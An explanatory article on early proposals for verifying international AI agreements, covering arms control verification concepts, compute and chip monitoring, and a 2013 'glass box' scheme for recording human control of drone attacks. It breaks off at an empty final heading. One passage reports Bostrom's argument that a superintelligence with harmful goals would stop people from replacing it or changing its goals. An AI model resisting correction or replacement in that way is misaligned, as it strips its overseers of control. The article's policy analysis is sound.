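# Early analyses of how compliance with international AI agreements could be verified, 2000 to 2022

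## What it means to verify an arms control agreement

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up certain weapons. Verification is how each state finds out whether the others are keeping their promise. Between 2000 and 2022, a small number of researchers asked whether states could verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, or a cap on the size of the AI systems that anyone may build. Most thought such agreements would be very hard to verify. A minority proposed ways to do it, first for weapons and later for the computer hardware that AI depends on. Both groups took much of their vocabulary, and their standard for adequate verification, from nuclear and chemical arms control.

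Verification, as the United Nations usually defines it, means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. This is the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A panel of experts from sixteen governments, including the United States, Russia and China, gave nearly the same definition in its report to the United Nations (2007). The panel added that the obligations may come from a treaty, a looser arrangement or a Security Council decision.

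Verification involves both gathering information and deciding whether it shows a breach, for example whether a photograph of an unexplained building amounts to one. The panel left that decision to the states themselves, even where an international body runs the inspections. Punishing a breach is a separate matter, and UNIDIR warns that verification cannot replace enforcement.

In computer science, verifying a program means checking whether it behaves as expected. Formal verification, the strictest kind, means proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets this meaning aside and uses the arms control one. A program can meet its specification even though the weapon that runs it violates a treaty. For example, if a treaty banned weapons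 that fire without a human decision, a drone that did so would be illegal even if its targeting program had been proven always to hit the target it selected.

### How much verification is enough

Inspectors can't see everything, so negotiators need some idea of how much can safely go undetected. The best-known answer comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the US Senate in 1988. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in nuclear test bans, quotes Nitze's test in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010). Under this test, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation early enough to respond effectively and so deny the other side the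 benefit of it.

Under Nitze's test, the timing of detection matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. Suppose that a hidden missile force needs three years to become useful and that a rival needs one year to build a counter to it. A monitoring system that finds the force after twenty-three months passes because the rival still has time to respond, but one that finds it only in the third year fails.

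Small violations do not count against the system at all. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles in its territory and that no verification regime could rule this out, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony. He argued that a secret force big enough to matter would be very expensive and risky, and that without test flights the Soviet military would have less and less reason to trust its hidden missiles. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, made a similar point to the same committee. He thought the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not an effective military force, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

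Nitze's test remained in use after the Cold War. The panel reporting to the United Nations wanted verification to catch a breach early enough for other states to counter the threat and deny the violator its gains, and Mittelsteadt adopted Nitze's wording for AI. The phrase "militarily significant" is the test's weak point. UNIDIR says its meaning depends on the weapons in question and on whether the parties are enemies or allies. For missiles, the parties can at least argue over a number. It is much less clear how many copies of a program, or how capable a program, would change the military balance.

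Verification can deter cheating even if it would probably miss any single violation. Suppose a treaty bans a type of missile launcher, and inspectors and satellites together have only a 10 per cent chance per year of finding any one hidden launcher. A state could probably hide one launcher, but one would give it little advantage. If it needs 20 to gain a real advantage and hides each at a separate site, the chance that all 20 stay hidden for a year is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one is found is about 88 per cent.

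Whether an 88 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on what a state could gain or lose by cheating. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss if caught, such as from sanctions or a rival's rearmament, then a state gains on average by cheating only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. With *p* at 88 per cent, the gain would have to be more than seven times the loss.

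The example favours the inspectors because it gives them 20 separate chances of discovery. If the state can fit all 20 launchers into one tunnel, the figure drops back to 10 per cent. The example also assumes that getting caught would harm the state, and UNIDIR points out that verification can do little to deter a state that is willing to bear the consequences. On the other hand, a real violator does not know the inspectors' odds. Dahlman's article for UNIDIR cites General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban for the US president in 2001 and argued that a verification system has some value even when it falls well short of detecting violations reliably, because a would-be evader cannot be certain of escaping discovery.

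### The inspector's tools

Treaties usually combine several tools, so that one covers the gaps in another. These are the common ones, as UNIDIR describes them:

- A declaration is a state's own statement of what it holds and where, for example the number of missiles at each base. It gives inspectors something to check.
- Routine inspections follow a regular schedule and imply no suspicion. The inspectors count or measure, then compare the result with the declaration.
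- Inspections on request, or challenge inspections, usually follow an accusation. Under a "red light" rule the visit goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, and under a "green light" rule it needs a vote in favour.
- Managed access is a set of rules by which the host protects unrelated secrets during a visit, for instance by putting shrouds over equipment or switching off certain computers.
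- Seals show whether anyone has entered a room or moved a machine since the last visit. Tags give each permitted item a unique identity, so that any untagged item is a violation and inspectors need not count the whole stock.
- National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Satellites are especially useful because they need no permission from the state below.

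A complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single banned item proves a violation. UNIDIR gives this as one reason the INF Treaty's negotiators settled on zero missiles instead of a small number.

Checking that a declaration is correct is fairly straightforward, as Dahlman notes for UNIDIR, but checking that it is complete is far harder because undeclared facilities are not on any inspection schedule. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme exposed this gap, and many states have since accepted wider access for nuclear inspectors.

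Every visit also reduces the host's secrecy. An inspector who comes to count missiles sees whatever else is at the base, and information that proves compliance may expose a military or commercial weakness. Writers on AI verification call this the transparency-security trade-off. The INF Treaty addressed one instance of it by letting inspectors X-ray missile canisters at a resolution high enough to identify the type of missile inside but too low to reveal its design. Some proposals for AI aim to confirm compliance with similarly limited disclosure, for example by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

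### The AI terms

An AI model, in the sense relevant to most of these proposals, is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets these weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a great many times. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer from a new input, without changing the weights. A drone performs inference when it recognises a tank in its camera image, though the training may have happened months earlier in a data centre in another country.

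A trained model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy to another machine. Reading the file does not help an inspector much. Mittelsteadt notes that machine learning can produce software that even very good engineers cannot decipher.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second completes about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and a thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days complete about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. An inspector who knows the number of chips at a site, their speed and how long they ran can therefore calculate the most training that could have been done there.

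An AI chip is a processor built for AI or well suited to it. Many are graphics processors, and others are custom designs. According to Mittelsteadt, AI chips differ from other processors in that they do many calculations in parallel, save time by using less precise numbers, reach their memory quickly, and have circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of a model's arithmetic. Developers use some of these chips for training and others for inference. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, so a machine without an AI chip may still contain AI.

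### Fingerprints for files

Several of the proposals rely on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common example, always produces a hash of 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins d7a8fbb307d78094. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins e4c4d8f3bf76b692 and has no visible resemblance to the first. Mittelsteadt put the whole Book of Genesis, 39,808 words, through the same function and got a string of the same length.

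The same file always produces the same hash. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to construct two different files that share a hash. (If outsiders can guess what the file might contain, they can hash each guess and compare, so the secrecy holds only for contents that are hard to guess.)

Suppose an inspector examines a drone's software, finds it lawful and records only its hash. A year later she hashes the software again. If the two hashes match, she can be confident that the file has not changed, even though the host never gave her a copy. If they differ, she knows the file has changed, but not whether the change is a new weapon function or a corrected spelling mistake. She also needs some other assurance that the drone runs the file she hashed.

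### Four things to check

"Verifying AI" could mean checking any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

One thing to verify is how a weapon behaves, in particular whether a human or the machine decided on an attack. Inspectors might look at records of the attack or watch a test, but from the outside a remotely controlled drone can look exactly like one that is deciding for itself.

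Verification can also focus on the software inside a machine. Mittelsteadt concentrates on this, asking whether a system such as a military drone contains AI and which of its functions that AI could control. Inspectors would need access to at least part of the code or the electronics, and the owner could change the software the day after they left.

An agreement might instead cover the training of a model, before anyone puts it into a weapon or a product. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that developers must stop training a large model if its skill at offensive hacking reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. The evidence would then be a data centre's records of what the chips computed and how the model scored.

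AI hardware is physical, so inspectors can count chips and perhaps seal or tag them, much as they do with missiles. From a count, they can tell how much training a site could have done, but not what the training was for, because the same chips serve civilian and military work.

The focus of the early literature shifted among these four. The first proposals dealt with what autonomous weapons do, later ones with the software inside them, and some from about 2018 onward with chips and training. A conclusion that AI can or cannot be verified may therefore hold for one of the four and fail for another. Baker, for instance, finds verification relatively tractable for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, but that helps little with a small drone whose model runs on an ordinary processor.

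## First doubts that AI research could be policed, 2000 to 2014

The earliest writers on the subject asked whether governments could stop or slow research toward machines as intelligent as people, and whether one government could tell that another had stopped. Nobody knew what building such a machine would take, so they had no particular weapon or factory to design an inspection around. They reasoned mostly by comparison with nuclear and biological weapons.

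Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the question in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the magazine Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, and he thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. The products of all three technologies could copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous developments by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

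Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". In his view, it gets harder the more the forbidden activity resembles legitimate activity. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to monitor, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and bomb tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. But companies would develop robots for ordinary customers. If a treaty allowed warehouse robots but banned robots that can design their own successors, an inspector might find the same motors, computers and engineers in both projects, and would have to study the software to tell them apart.

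Joy therefore expected inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a larger scale than ever before, covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets, so he wanted new protections for intellectual property. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

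Joy did not say how any of this would work in practice, and biological weapons were not an encouraging model. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after joining. Joy's description of the danger also suggested that inspections would be harder than he admitted. He wrote that the new technologies would not require large facilities or rare raw materials, and that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. If he was right, inspectors might have no suspicious facilities to visit.

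The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Others made the same objection, arguing that if one country regulated the research, it would move ahead in another. Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that people who argued this way sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He examined how closely AI resembles the nuclear case.

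### The argument that research cannot be monitored

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, called verification "a nonstarter" for a worldwide agreement to give up "strong AI", meaning machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He said the same of a narrower agreement on AI weapons.

McGinnis thought a violator would gain a military advantage. Computing power was already central to national defence, so a state that kept working on AI while others stopped would get ahead. He thought American restraint would only strengthen the incentive for "rogue nations" to develop AI. He wanted the United States to fund research on AI that would not harm people, with panels of scientists choosing the projects.

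Shulman and Armstrong (2011) took the dangers of AI much more seriously than McGinnis did but saw the same difficulty. They were writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become able to design their own successors and progress speeds up enormously. They wrote that an agreement to prevent a race toward this point would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each country.

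Put together, the pessimistic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To verify a limit on AI research, inspectors must be able to find research that a state has not declared.
2. Inspectors can find a secret nuclear programme because it needs rare materials, large specialised equipment and a lot of money.
3. AI research needs only skilled people and ordinary computers.
4. Skilled people and ordinary computers are everywhere, and most of what they do is legal.
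5. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor researchers and computers everywhere.
6. States will not permit monitoring on that scale, or could not carry it out.

The conclusion is that states cannot verify a limit on AI research.

McGinnis gave most of the arguments for the premise about people and ordinary computers. He argued that building a nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and requires substantial infrastructure, while strong AI might be reached by many routes, some still undiscovered. Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the research, and he thought someone could even do it in a garage. He concluded that a government would struggle to enforce a ban among its own residents, let alone check on a foreign country.

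He also argued that international institutions were already unable to verify a ban on nuclear weapons. This is too sweeping for nuclear arms control as a whole, since inspectors checked the elimination of missiles under the INF Treaty. The argument is more persuasive for secret bomb programmes, which are more like secret AI research.

If inspectors can learn nothing from the equipment, they could try to learn what they need from the researchers. McGinnis doubted that Joy's oath would help. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would not let their scientists honour it, and private industry would pay scientists well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply might be unable to, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

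This last objection also applies to inspectors. An inspector who read every paper a laboratory wrote in a year, including the secret ones, would still have to decide whether a faster method for recognising speech was a step toward a forbidden machine. Even with complete access, she could not tell unless the treaty defined the forbidden work in terms of something she could observe.

McGinnis was somewhat unfair to treat the oath as Joy's main idea, because Joy had also called for inspections and transparency. But inspectors need sites to visit, so McGinnis's point about garages is also an objection to inspections.

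### Why ordinary computers seemed to be enough

In 2010 it was reasonable to think that hardware would not limit AI for long. McGinnis relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He expected computers to match the hardware capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030, and to become about a million times more powerful within thirty years. The harder problem was writing the software, which mainly required good ideas.

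Recent successes were consistent with these doubts. McGinnis cited driverless cars that could navigate city traffic, and a car entered by Carnegie Mellon University had won a government-sponsored race for such vehicles in 2007. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs much better than its competitors, on two graphics cards made for video games. Inspectors looking for similar work would have had to consider university departments and private homes.

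McGinnis's assumption that advanced AI would not depend on a large industrial process weakened when developers found that they could get much better models by using far more computing power for training. The leading models came to need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Some later proposals rely on this need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the number of operations used in training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. An opinion piece in Persuasion argues that states could monitor a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process.

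But higher training costs removed only part of the problem. Inventing a better training method can take much less hardware than training a leading model, and such a method could later let a violator do more with fewer chips. The 2025 proposal would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Another draft treaty covers the verification of research restrictions in a separate provision, Article IX, and says that reports to the treaty's council should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Joy had recognized the need to protect such information in 2000.

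The change also affected the pessimists' arguments unequally. McGinnis's argument depended on the hardware being cheap and common. Shulman and Armstrong wrote only that AI research requires skilled researchers and "computing hardware", and they assumed that inspectors would monitor both. If dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can ignore most of the world's computers, so the monitoring Shulman and Armstrong described would be much less intrusive.

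### Would high stakes make states accept inspectors?

Even if AI research needed intrusive monitoring, states might agree to it if they were frightened enough. Shulman and Armstrong made this argument most clearly. They argued that one more nuclear power is a limited threat, because deterrence has been fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion in one country, however, could endanger every other country, either through an accident or by giving the first developer military dominance. States would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, and might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

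They did not think this settled the matter. AI also promised large benefits in health and wealth, which governments would be reluctant to give up because of a distant and unfamiliar danger. They thought an outright ban would seem to require strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They were more hopeful about an agreement under which the major powers developed AI more carefully and shared the benefits.

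High stakes also increase the temptation to cheat. If success would bring military dominance worth 100 times the penalty for getting caught, a state would gain on average by cheating unless inspectors caught more than 99 per cent of violators. Fear of an accident makes cheating less attractive, but only to a state that believes in the danger. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic view of the risks to be more likely to take the lead, and those states are the least likely to be persuaded by the argument from high stakes.

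Better monitoring technology might reduce the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 paper for the point that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that if early AI systems gave some states a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those states could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else. That might slow the race, but it differs from mutual verification because the weaker states might be unable to check what the enforcers were doing.

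Inspections could even make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the risk. A team that learns that a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. But the result applies to a race without an agreement. If inspections enforce a limit on all the teams, the same knowledge could reassure them that nobody is about to win.

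### Secrecy or speed

McGinnis thought secrecy was the main thing that would defeat an agreement. Inspectors could miss a small project for decades, so his argument would hold even if AI advanced slowly. Joy, by contrast, put more emphasis on the difficulty of telling forbidden work from permitted work, although he also warned that the last step to a self-replicating technology might come suddenly.

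Shulman and Armstrong argued that secrecy would make an AI agreement hard to verify and that rapid progress would make it hard to enforce. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the American lead did not last. In an intelligence explosion, a lag of only a few months could leave a country many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Other countries can punish a state after it violates a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

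Speed therefore makes Nitze's test of timely detection much harder to pass. If inspectors find a secret missile force a month too late, the other states are vulnerable for about a month while they finish their response, but after the same delay in finding a secret AI project, they may never be able to respond.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another reason why late detection might be useless. He argued that a superintelligence with harmful goals would prevent people from replacing it or changing those goals, in which case even the violator could not undo the violation.

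Bostrom discussed monitoring in connection with a "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough for complete world domination. According to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, he expected governments to want to nationalise a project that might achieve this, and thought that strong international institutions might place it under international control. Either step depends on the authorities identifying the right project in time. McGinnis worried about hidden laboratories, but officials could also know about a project and fail to see its importance. Bostrom's section on unification by treaty concerns the period after the transition to machine intelligence, when it would be too late to restrain the research that led there.

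Readers of the book discussed the speed of AI progress online in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional without rapid changes. Another participant, SteveG, pointed out that the world may already have many times the hardware needed to run a new AI technique by the time someone invents it. He suggested that if states reached an international agreement in advance, it might restrict advanced AI to a limited amount of hardware for a time. He did not say how anyone would verify the limit.

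## The 2013 proposal to record human control of every attack

A weapon gives inspectors something more definite to examine than research does, because an attack happens at a particular time and place. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) designed a verification system around this fact. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small network of experts that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. They conceded that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive, so they proposed verifying that a human had ordered each attack.

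### Why they did not rely on inspecting software

A permitted weapon may differ very little from a banned one. Gubrud and Altmann envisioned a treaty that would still allow remotely controlled drones, whose operators watch video from the aircraft and decide when to fire. Such a drone might also find, track and rank targets by itself while it waits for the operator's "go" signal. Changing a software setting could be enough to remove the need for that signal. Altmann later pointed out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even if inspectors read the program and found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly upload a different version.

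Inspectors also can't always tell from the outside of a weapon whether it can act alone. If a drone has neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator, they can reasonably infer that it does. But a drone with a link may still be able to act without it, as Gubrud (2014) noted in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post he wrote with Altmann on ICRAC's website. A ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be much easier to verify, since most such vehicles have no room for people and inspectors could recognise them on sight. In 2024 Altmann still considered this the best rule for verification, but around 40 countries had armed drones by then, and he did not expect those countries to give them up soon.

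Gubrud accepted in his post that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical, but he thought states could instead verify a requirement that an accountable person decide on each use of violent force. ICRAC's Berlin Statement of 2010 had already held at least one person responsible for every such decision, and Gubrud's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012) had suggested "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a convention. The principle helps with verification because equipment can record a human order when someone gives it, but cannot record the absence of a hidden function.

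The treaty would still ban the development, testing and production of autonomous weapons. It might exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, which people are too slow to stop, as long as a human supervised the defences and they never targeted people.

### How the system would work

The system depends on two "glass boxes", one at the operator's console and one on the weapon. These are recorders whose hardware and software are open for everyone to examine, unlike those of a black box. The process has eight steps:

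1. The operator and the commander use physical keys to activate the weapon. The keys hold codes that identify them, and each person is responsible for keeping their own key safe.
2. The console records the video and other data that the operator sees, along with the commands the operator gives. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the system saves the stretch of data that leads up to and includes the selection of the target and the order to fire. The state keeps this record.
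4. The console's glass box stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. The hash and the time together make up the "use of force identifier".
5. The weapon's glass box detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. It logs the time and a hash of the weapon's own data, which the state also keeps.
6. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends the identifier over the radio link to the weapon's box, which stores it.
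7. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically. They check that the boxes work and that the state has installed them properly, then download the contents.
8. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the matching record. It hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

The state can therefore keep its video secret for months and still prove later that nobody has altered it. Gubrud and Altmann argued that someone who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless strings of characters. This slightly understates the risk, because each identifier also contains a time, and a list of times would reveal how often a state attacks.

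Gubrud and Altmann also wanted states to be able to reveal only the relevant details of a record. A single hash does not allow this, because an inspector needs the whole file to recompute it. The console would have to hash the parts separately, so that a state could, for example, hand over the list of commands without the video. They described their proposal as a conceptual sketch and did not work out this detail.

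### Two invented attacks

Suppose inspectors download the following times after two drone strikes:

| Event | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| The console's box logs the order to fire | 14:02:31 | 14:10:12 |
| The weapon's box logs the launch | 14:02:33 | 14:10:05 |
| The weapon's box receives the identifier | 14:02:34 | 14:10:13 |

In the first attack, the order comes two seconds before the launch. The identifier's arrival shows that the drone was in contact with the console at about that time. The treaty organisation asks for the record, and the state hands over a file with the right hash. The video shows the operator selecting a truck and then pressing the firing control. All of this is consistent with human control.

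In the second attack, the drone fired seven seconds before the console logged an order. It may have fired by itself, and someone may have sent an order afterwards to hide this. The state cannot hide the discrepancy by editing its files, because the organisation already has the times. But a faulty clock could produce the same discrepancy, so the inspectors would have to test the clocks too. If the drone's clock had been three seconds slow in the first attack, a lawful attack would have looked unlawful.

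Most requests for records would follow a suspicious attack, but Gubrud suggested that there might also be a quota of random checks. If a state carried out 1,000 attacks in a year, 20 of them autonomous, and the organisation examined 50 at random, the chance of examining at least one of the 20 would be about 65 per cent. Gubrud thought that rigorous checks on suspected cases would be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons at all. That depends on whether inspectors would recognise a violation when they examined the record of it.

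### Whether the operator really decided

The times from the first attack would be the same if the drone's software had found the truck and told the operator to fire, and the operator had obeyed without thinking. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove even that a particular person gave the command. They aimed for a trail of evidence that would be hard to forge.

The hash makes forgery harder because it fixes the contents of the record soon after the attack. A state that wanted to use faked video would have to produce it almost immediately, before it knew which attacks the inspectors would ask about. It would be much easier to have a real soldier at the console approve whatever the machine suggests, and every part of that record would be authentic.

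Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this with rules about how people make the decision. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment or target recognition, and must otherwise hold fire. The treaty might also require the operator to take one unmistakable action to start the attack and, if there is any doubt about which target is meant, a separate one beforehand to select it.

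The record could expose some breaches of these rules. If the video was too blurred to identify anyone, or if the operator approved 30 targets in a minute, inspectors would have good reason to doubt that a person had made a considered decision. But the record could not show what the commander was thinking, so if the machine recommended a target and the commander agreed, inspectors usually couldn't tell whether the commander would have reached the same conclusion alone.

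Inspectors would also need an agreed standard to judge the record against. According to Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, diplomats came to speak of "meaningful human control", which had to be more than mindless button-pushing in response to information a machine had processed. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, called this standard useless without further refinement and recommended a test based on time, geography and discernment. Until states agree on such a test, two inspectors could examine the same authentic record and disagree about whether it shows a violation.

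### Attacks without a usable record

The treaty would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. A drone hidden from the organisation would have no glass box, or none that inspectors would read. Undeclared facilities pose the same familiar problem, but a drone is much easier to hide than a missile factory. If outsiders could show that the state had carried out an attack, the lack of an identifier for the attack would be suspicious, but the state could deny that the drone was its own.

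For such cases, inspectors would need evidence from outside the state's records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests several kinds. Sensors might show that a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or that hundreds of drones adapted to events together in ways human operators could hardly coordinate. Investigators could also examine crashed drones, since one that could not receive remote commands probably operated autonomously.

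Kallenborn acknowledges that each of these clues has limits. Drones that follow preprogrammed routes can also fly in large numbers without many operators, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. He also argues that a drone without a specialised AI chip is unlikely to be autonomous. This seems too strong, since ordinary processors can also run AI, and he mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball guns at home.

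Lost communications would also weaken the evidence. If an enemy jammed the radio link just after a lawful order, the identifier would never reach the weapon. The console would still hold its own identifier and the full record, so inspectors could compare the times, but they would lose the evidence that the weapon had been in contact with that console. A state that had used an autonomous weapon could blame jamming for the gap. Sauer lists not needing a vulnerable radio link among the main attractions of autonomy, so inspectors would have the least evidence in the conditions where states most want autonomous weapons.

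A stricter design might send the identifier with the firing order and stop the weapon from firing without the identifier. Every lawful attack would then leave an identifier on the weapon. But the owner might alter the software or electronics that block firing, so inspectors would have to check them.

Some weapons destroy themselves when they attack, and the glass box on board would be lost with them. In 2024 Altmann proposed that, immediately before the attack, these weapons send their data to the control station, where the glass boxes would store both hashes. This saves the evidence but puts both sets of data at one station, so inspectors would no longer have a separate recorder on the weapon to compare with the console.

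A state at war might also refuse to cooperate. Gubrud and Altmann assumed that states would accept inspections and recording devices if these revealed very little and did not cost too much. In return, a state could show that it was complying and refute false accusations. Altmann later ruled out monitoring attacks as they happen, because this could impede military action and give enemies useful information. The organisation would wait until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much longer than a year. It could also collect hashes through a secure channel from a server run by the state, so it would not have to send inspectors to every control station each time.

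These changes make refusal less likely and harder to excuse. Once the organisation holds a hash, the state can hardly claim that no record existed. It can still claim that the file is lost or remains too sensitive to release, and neither claim proves a violation. The delay is also a serious weakness under Nitze's test of timely detection, because the war may have ended within a year of the attack.

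### Autonomy held in reserve

The records describe past attacks, so they cannot reveal an autonomous mode that a state has prepared but not yet used. A state could comply for years, then switch the mode on when a war began. Gubrud and Altmann recognised a significant risk of such preparations, especially for weapons designed to attack major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms.

They replied that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development, including tests under full autonomous control. A programme on that scale would be hard to conceal. Gubrud's post added that national intelligence should detect any banned activity large enough to pose a strategic threat, and that inspectors could routinely visit the places where states develop, test and build remotely operated weapons. The treaty would also make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations, so a large programme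 would involve many potential informants.

The reply resembles Nitze's argument that the Soviet military would lose confidence in hidden missiles it could not test. But a missile test is visible from a distance, while a drone choosing its own targets on a test range may look just like one with a human operator. If the treaty allows drones that do everything except make the final decision to attack, a state can also test most of the technology legally and try out the rest in simulations. The argument is therefore stronger for a new kind of swarm, which would need large exercises, than for a hidden autonomous mode in an ordinary drone.

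Gubrud and Altmann thought that their whole package, including inspections, investigations and the glass boxes, would be enough for weapons aimed at people and at military targets without strategic importance. For strategic weapons, where successful cheating would gain the most, states might have to develop stronger measures and add them to the treaty later.

Gubrud and Altmann did not think every ban needs strong verification. States regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither has any compliance measures. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because, as Sauer observed, they matter more to armed forces than blinding lasers do. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons needed a strong set of compliance measures, because the weapons could offer military advantages and it would be easy to break the ban.

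### What happened to the proposal

The idea attracted little attention at first. Gubrud briefed a UN advisory board in March 2014, but the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014) records only that he spoke about emerging technologies. In his ICRAC post, he complained that the working paper had not been widely recognized. (The post is dated April 2014, but it refers to a meeting of experts then under way in Geneva. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates an expert meeting on these weapons to May 2014, so Gubrud may have written the post a year later than its date suggests.) Sauer cited the working paper in 2016 as an example of what "a few arms control experts" were doing about verification.

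Altmann still defended the basic design in 2024. He saw no large technical obstacle, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. He thought the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, and that the main problem was a lack of political will.

His point about cost is convincing for a large drone that flies many missions, but less convincing for cheap drones that fly once. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and a treaty organisation could hardly inspect a glass box on every one. Altmann's arrangement for weapons that destroy themselves would help because it puts the boxes at the control stations, but the organisation would still have to track a huge number of weapons and attacks.

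Engineers have proposed similar recorders for other purposes. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) describes a tamper-proof recorder on board an autonomous drone that would store everything the drone's sensors collect, with time stamps, and every action the drone takes in response. The recorder would help people audit the drone's decisions and supply data for training its software. A state that kept detailed records of its human operators' attacks to comply with the treaty might later be able to use them to train a machine to choose targets.

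Altmann acknowledged that engineers still had to develop the glass boxes and the communications with the treaty organisation, and test them in simulations. Researchers also had to study systematically how states might cheat and how to stop them, and work out how the system would cover automatic defences against missiles. Later tests on real hardware would need states to cooperate, and he cited joint work by Britain and Norway on nuclear verification as a model. He suggested that states could begin using secure records before any treaty existed, by giving the hashes to a trusted intermediary who could later confirm that a recording was authentic.

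## The dispute over whether an autonomous weapons ban could be checked, 2014 to 2022

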